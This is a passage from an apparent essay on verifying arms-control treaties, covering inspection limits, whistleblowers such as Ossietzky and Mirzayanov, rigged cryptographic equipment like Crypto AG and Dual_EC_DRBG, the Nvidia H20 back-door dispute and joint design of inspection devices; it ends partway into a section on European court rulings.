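Iran may also be refusing inspections to hide its remaining enriched uranium, or to use uncertainty about the stockpile as leverage in negotiations. Before the strikes, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The public evidence does not show how much each motive matters.

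The second war began on February 28, 2026, and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access anywhere else. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for noncompliance, for the first time in 20 years. By mid-November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though being unable to verify is not evidence of diversion. Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return gradually. Iran had not publicly accepted a timetable.

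### Limiting what inspectors can learn

UNMOVIC's main safeguard, hiring inspectors as international staff, cannot work when two rivals inspect each other directly, because each sends its own officials. Treaties usually let the host reject individual inspectors, which offers some protection against known spies. The host can also abuse this right. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

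Managed access limits what inspectors can see once they arrive, through measures such as shrouds and restricted routes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for "challenge" inspections, which one member can demand of another. The host may remove sensitive papers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that inspectors do not learn unrelated industrial secrets. If it denies full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. The IAEA's stronger inspection agreements and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also provide for managed access.

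The host of a challenge inspection can also ask the inspectors to enter only some of its buildings and let them choose which. If a base has 40 buildings and banned work takes place in two of them, inspectors who choose 10 at random have a 44 percent chance of entering at least one of the two. Choosing 20 raises the chance to 76 percent and still leaves half of the buildings closed, though the host cannot know in advance which ones.

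Managed access does little if the host does not want inspections at all. The Acronym Institute's *Iraq-UN Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) records that Iraq again promised unrestricted access. In return, UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate security and sovereignty concerns, and diplomats were to accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Iraq stopped all inspections less than six months later.

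States can limit what inspection equipment collects by agreeing on its design. In Baghdad, the United States could hide antennas in the equipment because its own technicians installed and maintained it. Hiding them would be much harder if both sides had to approve the design and could take a sample device apart. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on detectors that would measure the radiation from weapons material but show an inspector only a red or green light. The inspector would learn whether the material met an agreed standard but nothing about the weapon's design, as long as neither side had rigged the device.

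Rules can also limit the intelligence that governments bring to an inspection body. Under the test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, a government requesting an inspection may rely on its own technical intelligence only if it gathered that intelligence in line with international law. Ifft suggested that governments could also direct inspectors to suspicious sites without revealing their sources. Inspectors would give such tips less weight at first, but over time they would learn which governments' tips were reliable. This works with a one-way rule like UNMOVIC's, since the government needs no information in return.

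A one-way rule is easier to enforce for documents than for people. Many of UNSCOM's experts returned to jobs with their own governments, and they still knew what they had seen inside Iraqi bases, regardless of any confidentiality agreement. Permanent international staff have less reason to pass on what they remember, but a host state still has to rely partly on trust that they won't.

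## Concealed weapons work and the punishment of people who report it

Inspectors who have the right to enter any building may still need someone to tell them which one to search. In the last years of British rule in Palestine, soldiers and police checked roads and ports and searched houses under curfew for the Jewish underground's arms workshops. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a study of how states might evade a weapons ban, reports that these searches found no more than one percent of the illegal arms. The workers in the workshops supported the underground army and kept quiet about what they were making.

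A government can also produce that silence by jailing people who talk, which was Sakharov's worry about closed societies. Jailing them lowers d, the partner's chance of detecting cheating in the earlier calculation, whatever the partner thinks of the government's character.

### Citizens as inspectors

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later campaigned for disarmament, called the public's part in checking treaties "societal verification". In *Societal Verification* (1993), he proposed that every state joining a ban on nuclear weapons should give its citizens the right and the legal duty to report breaches to an international authority. He thought detection that worked 90 to 95 percent of the time was good enough for other weapons, but that technical checks alone would not be enough for a nuclear ban, because a state that hid a few bombs could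 blackmail the rest in a world without nuclear weapons.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century (2023)*, a report on a Princeton workshop, traces the idea, which predates its name, to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation later wanted governments to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewards and asylum for informants. In 1961 Szilard suggested that the accused government pay a tax-free award of a million dollars and get it back if the information proved false.

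Melman estimated that a secret force of 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labor, so a great many people would know something about it. In his plan, the inspectors would publish an address and constantly post test letters to it from all over the country to check whether the government was stopping their mail. They would protect anyone who reported a violation and, if necessary, help them leave the country.

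If n people know about a forbidden project and each has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and p at one in 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. If fear of prison cuts p to one in 10,000, the chance drops to about 10 percent. A government can also reduce n by dividing up the work so that few employees know what they are making, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. This assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic for a closed town where everyone has passed the same loyalty checks.

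In March 1958, pollsters asked people in six countries whether they would tell an international inspectorate about someone secretly making banned weapons. Between 50 percent (in Britain) and 83 percent (in Japan) said yes. Rotblat took this as evidence that enough people would report their own government. But the question mentioned only "someone" in the country, so respondents may have pictured a criminal gang, and nobody told them that they might go to prison for reporting. The pollsters had no comparable data for the Soviet bloc, and Melman conceded that inspectors there would have to work with almost no help from the public.

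Rotblat was more hopeful about dictatorships. He argued that a dictatorship that refused to join would reveal its intentions, while one that joined would have to accept monitoring offices where citizens could report. He added that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But a duty to report protects informants only if the courts will enforce it against the government. A dictatorship could accept Rotblat's clause and then jail an informant on a pretext such as embezzlement. States have not tried the clause. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree on one.

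Outsiders now do some of this work with commercial satellite images and videos posted online. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credited such methods with helping to persuade many people that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, although doubts remained about which weapons were used and by whom. Ifft reports a suggestion to replace the term "national technical means" with "national means and methods", since even small states can consult open sources. But satellite images can't show what is in a laboratory notebook, which is one reason proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on whistleblowers.

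### Ossietzky and the secret German air force

The Versailles treaty of 1919 banned Germany from having an air force. In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, edited by the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser about two disguised military flying units. One was presented as the coastal division of the airline Lufthansa. The other, "Department M", had moved across a Berlin airfield and changed its name, so the defense minister would not have to explain the M if a member of parliament asked about it again. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, and Kreiser hinted that some were abroad. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany two years earlier, so the press was one of the few checks left inside the country.

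In November 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. According to the Federal Court of Justice, which later refused to reopen the case (BGH 1992), the 1931 judges held that nobody had a right to criticize breaches of international law in public, and that a citizen who wanted the law enforced had to go to the German authorities.

In 1928 the court faulted two other journalists for not reporting to the defense ministry, but their lawyers said the ministry never responded to such reports. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, quotes a later minister who admitted that this had been a problem. The court also considered the Versailles treaty binding on states but not on their citizens, so a journalist could not cite it in his defense. Rotblat's clause was meant to solve this problem by writing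 the right to report into each country's own law.

The prosecution backfired abroad. An army expert had to testify that the two units were real before the court could convict anyone of revealing them, and the *New York Evening Post* wrote that the judgment had in effect confirmed the accusation. Germany's chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, had argued in 1922 that prosecuting such disclosures did more harm than the disclosures themselves because it suggested that the government had something to hide. For the same reason, the Foreign Office tried to stall Ossietzky's trial. But a conviction did not always mean that the court accepted a report as true. In 1928 it convicted the other two journalists for reports that it considered false.

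Tscheu doubts that the trials silenced many people. The supreme court convicted only eleven journalists of this kind of treason, most of them with communist ties, and parliament repeatedly shortened sentences by amnesty. One of the men convicted in 1928 even signed a contract to publish reports while in custody. Ossietzky was free by December 1932, but the Nazis arrested him again within weeks of taking power and sent him to a concentration camp. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

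It is less clear how much Germany's treaty partners learned from the article. The satirist Kurt Tucholsky, in *Für Carl v. Ossietzky*, insisted that his friend had betrayed nothing because the French already knew, and that the harm came from the facts rather than their disclosure. If the French did already know, the article was nearly useless as verification. When Ossietzky's daughter asked for a retrial, two historians supported her with similar claims, but the judges found no proof that the French had known these particular details beforehand. The earliest French intelligence report the historians could point to was dated six days after the article appeared.

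One of the historians thought that by 1929 the Allies knew of serious violations but not of the systematic plans for an air force, and that Kreiser had added details. This estimate seems the most reasonable. The Allies tolerated much of what they knew, so better evidence might not have changed their policy.

### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, but the convention has no routine inspections and, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, no body to implement it. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and expanded its own biological weapons program at about the same time, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization.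 The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. When the US government asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials gave the same explanation. Without medical evidence, American experts disagreed for years about whether to believe it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, thought it plausible.

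President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. The pathologists' samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which bad meat could not explain. The team's map showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. Since 1979, the two pathologists had held evidence that would settle the dispute, but they could not safely publish it until the Soviet Union collapsed.

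No senior insider spoke to the West until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. If 30,000 people had known the truth and each had had a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance that all of them would stay silent for 15 years. Either fear and loyalty made people much less likely to report than that, or far fewer people knew. Both are probably true. Soviet officials told many employees that they were doing defensive or civilian research, which would have reduced the number who knew.

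After Pasechnik's defection, the Soviet Union let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. That December, a Soviet group toured American sites. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, had believed that the United States was still making biological weapons, but he later wrote that the tour convinced him otherwise. He emigrated in 1992, described the Soviet program in detail, and became one of the West's best sources on it.

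In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open first their civilian and then their military biological sites to each other. They exchanged visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994 but could not agree on rules for visiting military ones, and the process had stalled by the mid-1990s. Russia wanted reciprocal access that the Western governments and their drug companies found uncomfortable. Some Russian generals also resumed denying what Yeltsin had admitted. No Western team ever entered the Russian military laboratories, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who left.

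### Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His job had included hiding traces of the institute's work from foreign spies. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moskovskiye Novosti* that the institute had created a powerful new nerve agent while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. They did not publish a formula. The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov the next month for revealing state secrets. Prosecutors tried him behind closed doors in early 1994, while scientists abroad campaigned for him, but dropped the case in March.

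Mirzayanov exposed a weakness in how inspectors would enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, but its routine declarations and inspections rely on lists of named chemicals. The new agents, now known as Novichok, were not on the lists, so an inspector could have checked every listed substance at a Russian plant without learning that they existed. Russia had not yet broken the convention when he disclosed them, because states could sign it only from January 1993 and it took effect in 1997.

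The convention's members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, a year after an attack with one of them in the English city of Salisbury and 27 years after the article. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the 1990s and spoke freely there, so Russia's prosecution of him cannot explain that delay. Western governments had their own reason to keep quiet, since public discussion of the formulas could have helped others make the agents. Societal verification is of limited use if governments do not act on the warnings they receive.

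### The American germ projects of 2001

By 2001, diplomats had spent more than six years drafting an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It combined declarations of relevant laboratories with visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. On July 25, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the diplomats that the United States would not accept it. He said the protocol would not improve verification, would do little to deter cheating, and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

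Six weeks later, on September 4, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on defense against biological weapons.

| Project | Agency | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Building and testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on open sale, and running it with harmless bacteria |
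| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test the American vaccine |

The US government said all of this was legal because its purpose was defensive. That argument is fairly persuasive for Projects Bacchus and Jefferson. The convention permits germs that have a protective use, Bacchus made no dangerous ones, and Jefferson needed only a small quantity to test a vaccine.

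Clear Vision is harder to defend. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and it contains no exception for protective work. Critics argued that a bomblet is a weapon whoever builds it. Defenders replied that the CIA had designed its copy for testing and so had no hostile purpose. According to the *Times*, government lawyers had also disagreed. The defenders' reading is possible, but it makes legality depend on intentions that other states cannot observe, and the Soviet Union could have made the same claim about its own bomblets.

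Other states might have found the defensive explanation easier to accept if they had heard it first. The convention's members are supposed to exchange annual declarations that cover their defensive programs, as a political commitment rather than a treaty duty. According to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*, the American declarations had left the project out. The omission was therefore probably not a breach of the convention, but it removed the main evidence that could have supported the American account. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, describe low participation in the system and concerns about whether members' declarations are complete and accurate.

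Washington's technical objection to the protocol had some merit. Ifft remarks that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons, so finding the equipment proves little. Melman had warned in 1958 that testing samples could wrongly clear a laboratory, because some dangerous strains grow only in a special medium that the inspectors might not know. Project Bacchus also showed that a team could build a germ factory from ordinary purchases.

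The objection about business secrets was also consistent with doubt that inspections would work, because a visit could expose a drug company's methods and still miss a hidden laboratory. But the *Times* reported that officials had cited the need to keep projects like these secret as a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. A treaty partner would then have to ask whether Washington had rejected the inspections because they would miss hidden weapons work or because they might reveal its own secret projects. In *The American Problem*, Mian (2003) lists the rejection alongside the American conditions on chemical weapons inspections. He argues that any system for checking compliance should be judged by how well it works on the most powerful state.

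Negotiations on the protocol collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system. NTI (2025) writes that the 2022 review conference gave members a new opening to discuss verification and transparency.

### Comparing states that leak with states that don't

The *Times* exposed Clear Vision about four years after it began, and the government did not prosecute the reporters. The Soviet program ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, even though it employed far more people who might have talked. Someone judging only by the number of scandals in the autumn of 2001 could still have concluded that the United States was the main violator of the convention.

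A count of a state's scandals is misleading because it reflects both how much the state hides and how often its secrets come out. A state that runs ten secret programs and sees half of them exposed will have five scandals. A state that runs 40 and sees one in 20 exposed will have two, although it runs four times as many programs.

The absence of scandal is also stronger evidence of compliance in an open state than in a closed one. Suppose a partner initially sees a 20 percent chance that each state is running a forbidden program. Such a program would have a 50 percent chance of becoming public within ten years in the open state and a 5 percent chance in the closed one. If ten years pass without a disclosure, the partner should lower its estimate to 11 percent for the open state but only to 19 percent for the closed one.

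A leak can therefore affect a treaty in opposite ways. In the earlier example, the leak lowered q, the partner's estimate of the chance that the other state would comply, so far that the treaty was worth signing again only with better detection. But a leak could also justify a somewhat higher d if it shows that officials in the exposed state talk to reporters and that the reporters can publish. A partner that already knew the country had a free press learns little from one more example, because it should already have included the effect in d.

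Open societies can also keep weapons work secret. The US Army sprayed bacteria that it considered harmless over San Francisco in 1950, and the public did not find out until 1976. Democracies punish informants too. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this work did not violate it.

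Independent analysts may partly correct the imbalance, since they can study satellite images of states where nobody dares to talk. The Princeton workshop report cautions that most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to look at countries their own governments already suspect. Closed states that are rivals of the West therefore get extra outside scrutiny, while friendly closed states may get little from anyone.

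How a government treats people who expose its secrets may be a better guide to its credibility for a treaty partner than the number of its scandals. Ebermayer's reasoning still applies, because other states can infer from a prosecution that there was something to hide and that the next witness will be more afraid. A law that lets officials report treaty breaches, and courts that have protected someone who did, would be evidence of credibility, and the partner could check both without entering a military base.

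## Secretly weakened equipment and technical standards

Inspectors cannot watch every missile or uranium store all year, so they leave equipment behind. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, a camera or radiation sensor records what happens nearby, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading the recordings as they are sent to the inspectors. Both sides have to believe that this equipment does only what the treaty allows.

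Inspectors worry that a device supplied by the host will hide cheating, as a seal that opens without leaving a trace would, while the host worries that a device supplied by the inspectors will be used to spy, as the antennas hidden in Baghdad were. A state known to have rigged equipment is therefore less valuable as a supplier, whether it is the host or the inspector.

In the earlier example, the partner's inspectors caught 90 percent of cheating and the treaty was worth 0.2 to the partner. Suppose the partner now has to rely on the other state's sensors, and sees a 20 percent chance that a cheating state would rig them to show nothing. Detection falls to 72 percent and the treaty is worth −0.16. The partner would not sign if it thought the chance of rigging was above about 11 percent. It could insist on its own sensors, but then the other state would have to trust those.

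### Crypto AG

From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes the operation, drawing on a classified CIA history and a parallel German account. At times, Crypto's machines had encrypted about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded.

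The machines scrambled messages with a long stream of characters that looked random. The NSA designed circuits that repeated this stream often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern, which could cut months of work to seconds. According to the German account, the flaws had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error.

Some customers stayed with Crypto even after they grew suspicious. Argentina believed that its machines had exposed its communications during the Falklands War of 1982, but a Crypto adviser working for the CIA blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging. After the resulting publicity, at least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*,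 the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article. Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

The Soviet Union and China, the kind of rivals with which the United States most needs verification, never bought from Crypto, because they already suspected its Western ties. The disclosure confirmed their suspicion, so it probably changed their view of American equipment less than it changed Italy's.

The affair also damaged Switzerland's value as a neutral supplier, which is a loss for arms control because neutral countries are obvious candidates to build treaty equipment. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company. The service used what it learned to break the weak ciphers itself, and no defense minister heard about it until 2019. The committee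 considered the cooperation with the American services lawful but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto's activities. It noted that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign spies a reason to use them as cover.

The committee believed Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and it thought this was partly because Swiss officials could test the machines or influence their design. It concluded that the government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. If every treaty party applied that rule to sensors and seals, none would accept equipment from another.

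Crypto International, a Swedish-owned firm that bought the company's brand in 2018, also suffered, although it denied any link to the CIA. It cut 80 jobs, largely because Switzerland stopped its exports, according to Swissinfo's *Crypto affair prompts tensions between Switzerland and Sweden*. The parliamentary committee thought the suspension of the firm's general export license had no legal justification.

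### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Computers usually make them with a generator, an algorithm that turns a short secret into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, in 2005, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2006.

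The standard specifies two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying P by a number s means adding together s copies of P. A computer can do this easily, but working backward from the result to s is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the resulting point, sQ. It then calculates sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as its next secret.

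Whoever chose the two points could have arranged for P to equal eQ and kept the number e. Multiplying the output point by e then gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

which reveals the next secret and therefore all later output. The generator withholds only 2 of the 32 bytes of each coordinate, as Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* explains. An attacker who knows e therefore has at most 65,536 possibilities to try, which takes a computer very little time. Anyone without e would have to solve the problem that makes the curve secure in the first place.

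The mathematics shows that a back door was possible, but not that the NSA kept the key. Other evidence makes a deliberate back door very likely. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) notes that the generator was much slower than its alternatives and that its output was less random. According to the patent history in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NSA knew by 2005 that such a back door was possible. In 2007, a change to the American standard made the back door easier to exploit. In September 2013, newspapers reported on memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the security company RSA had made the generator a default in its software under a secret $10 million deal with the NSA.

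Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that NIST took Dual_EC_DRBG out of its draft guidance in April 2014, more than six months after the leak. NIST made the removal final in 2015, and it also reviewed how it develops standards. Because the law requires NIST, a civilian agency, to consult the NSA, the NSA's conduct had put NIST's own credibility at risk.

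The flaw had been in a public document all along. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out the possible back door in 2007, but the standard stayed in force for years.

### Why allies rejected Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013, designed for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. In the first consultation, Russia supported them, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, objected.

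Many of the experts wanted to know how the NSA had designed the ciphers. A cipher of this type scrambles data in repeated rounds, and designers add more rounds than known attacks can break. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks 30, its security margin is 25 percent. The NSA claimed a margin of more than 25 percent for every version. Critics used the agency's own figures to calculate margins of 12.5 to 27.8 percent for all but the smallest version of Simon, and at most 18.2 percent for Speck. The NSA employees editing the draft standard would not say whether the agency knew in 2013 of the attacks that academics published later, or whether it knew of others.

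The objectors also remembered the earlier generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, Ashur and Luykx, who both took part in the ISO discussions, recalled that an NSA delegate at a 2015 meeting in India called Dual_EC_DRBG the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologized and argued that it was time to move on. More than a dozen experts feared that the new ciphers would give the NSA a back door, according to a Reuters report that Firstpost published as *Mistrust among US allies leads international experts to force NSA to step* (2017). The Japan Times (2017) reported that the doubters included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel.

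The NSA said it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. None of the objectors demonstrated a back door. The agency gave up the smaller versions, which were the easiest to attack, but the draft still struggled to win the two-thirds of national votes it needed, excluding abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
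| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the threshold, but the objections continued and ISO held a third. In April 2018, at a meeting in China, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The committee cited the NSA's refusal to disclose more about the design, and said the decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. That November, ISO adopted both ciphers in separate standards for radio identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

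Allies acted on distrust here without proof of a new offense. However, most countries that voted for or against the ciphers supported them, and the fullest account of the dispute comes from two of the experts involved. The NSA's refusal to answer questions may have mattered as much as its history. A page at East Carolina University quotes Tomer Ashur, the Belgian representative, as saying, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." The damage spread from one NSA cryptographic design to another but stayed within that subject, as Downs and Jones's theory of subject-specific reputations would predict.

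### China and the Nvidia H20

The American company Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that the US government would let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches or spyware either.

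The Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to confirm the location of export-controlled chips, mainly to catch smuggling. In one method, a server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This check does not require the ability to read the customer's data or switch off the chip, but a Chinese customer would find it hard to confirm that the software performing the check did nothing else.

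China's allegation is unproven. The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and a proposal to add a feature to future chips does not show that chips already on sale have it. China also had other reasons to complain, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was in a dispute with Washington over export controls. Suppose an outside observer saw a 5 percent chance of a back door, and thought China would allege one 80 percent of the time if it existed and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. The allegation should raise the observer's estimate only to about 7 percent.

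In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause production. Press reports that month said American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers probably made the Chinese claim more believable, though a tracker added to a shipment is not evidence of a back door in a chip. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could show customers where their chips were. The same month, President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, to China.

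American officials can easily see a location check as a modest way to enforce a rule, while Chinese officials, with Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG as precedents, can see it as a backdoor. Proposals to monitor AI training through chips face the same problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among its severe security challenges.

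### Building a device that both sides can believe

Before a device can be used to inspect nuclear warheads, the host must be satisfied that it is safe and reveals no secrets (certification), and the inspectors must be satisfied that it measures accurately (authentication). These requirements conflict because each side would prefer to keep control of the device. The host is also unlikely to let the device leave the building once it has measured a real warhead, in case it has stored something secret.

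Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway make them. Norwegian inspectors would therefore have to confirm facts about a warhead without learning how it was built. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the owners of a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed the weapon through its dismantlement, using seals and other measures to check that nobody had replaced any parts. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the two countries practiced managed access at a more sensitive site.

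The partners also jointly designed an information barrier, a detector that shows only a red or green light, like the ones American, Russian and IAEA specialists had worked on earlier. Cobalt-60 gives off gamma rays at two characteristic energies, so the device could check for peaks at those energies and show green only if it detected both.

The two sides must set the standard for a green light in advance. If inspectors could change the threshold and measure again, they could narrow a secret value to one of 1,024 equal ranges with ten yes-or-no answers. In the exercise, a green light showed only that a container held cobalt-60, not that the object the hosts first presented was the declared weapon.

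Joint design means neither side has to accept a complete device from the other. Each can question every component and reject what it doesn't understand, which the ISO delegates could not do with Simon and Speck. But whoever manufactures the device could still alter individual copies.

Random selection guards against that. Suppose the host builds ten supposedly identical detectors, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and another five to take apart. If the host rigs one detector, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50 percent chance that they will take it apart. If the host rigs all ten, every detector the inspectors take apart will be rigged. But they still have to recognize the fault, and Crypto's engineers were told to accept flaws that the company's owners had designed to look like mistakes. Random selection does not help if the approved design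 itself contains a weakness nobody has noticed.

Open hardware, whose full design anyone may study, makes such a weakness harder to hide. But experts could read the whole Dual_EC_DRBG standard and still not find out whether anyone held e. Negotiators can deal with that particular danger by jointly generating any unexplained constants through a procedure whose result neither side can control.

Simple parts are also easier to check for tampering. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around a processor from the 1970s, made long before anyone could have rigged it for this purpose. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine under a microscope. A leading AI chip has tens of billions, too many to check this way. Baker and colleagues propose developing open, heavily vetted designs for the security features of AI chips, and methods for checking whether a scanned chip matches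 its published design.

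## When allies and courts withhold cooperation

The ISO delegates who voted against the NSA's ciphers distrusted the agency, but no law required them to vote that way. In other cases, a government's own law forbids it to help a state that violates rights. A judge can then stop ministers from helping, even if they trust the other state completely and want to cooperate. European courts developed much of this law in cases about extradition, secret prisons and personal data. In late 2025, similar legal concerns may have led Britain to withhold intelligence from the United States.

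### Extradition and the promises that allow it

Virginia wanted to try Jens Soering, a German citizen detained in Britain, for two murders that could carry the death penalty. The British government agreed to extradite him. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Soering v. The United Kingdom* (1989) that extraditing him would breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The court had no power over Virginia's prisons because the United States is not a party to the convention. But Britain is a party, and it would breach the convention by handing Soering over if there were substantial grounds to believe that he faced a real risk of such treatment.

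The court objected to the six to eight years that condemned prisoners in Virginia typically spent on death row in harsh conditions, and it took account of Soering's mental state and his age, 18 at the time of the killings. It did not hold that the death penalty was inhuman in itself. Virginia's prosecutor had promised only to tell the sentencing judge that Britain opposed an execution. The ruling held up the extradition until Washington promised that Soering would not stand trial for capital murder. Britain handed him over in January 1990.

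Courts then had to decide when to believe such promises. In *Othman v. the United Kingdom* (2012), about a preacher whom Britain wanted to deport to Jordan, the court listed questions for judges to ask, including whether the receiving state has kept similar promises, whether anyone can check that it keeps this one, and whether its legal system protects people from torture. The court added that a country's general human rights situation rarely makes all its promises worthless. Like Downs and Jones, the judges considered the state's record on similar promises, but they also considered its wider conduct. They accepted Jordan's promise not to torture the preacher, partly because a Jordanian organization would visit him. But they blocked the deportation because his trial might use evidence the authorities had obtained by torturing other people.

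### States that helped the CIA detain people

At the end of 2003, Macedonian officers arrested Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom they wrongly suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda. They held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which kept him in a secret prison in Afghanistan for more than four months. The anti-torture group REDRESS explains in *European Court’s landmark ruling finds rendition involved torture* that American courts barred his claims because they might reveal classified information, so he sued Macedonia instead.

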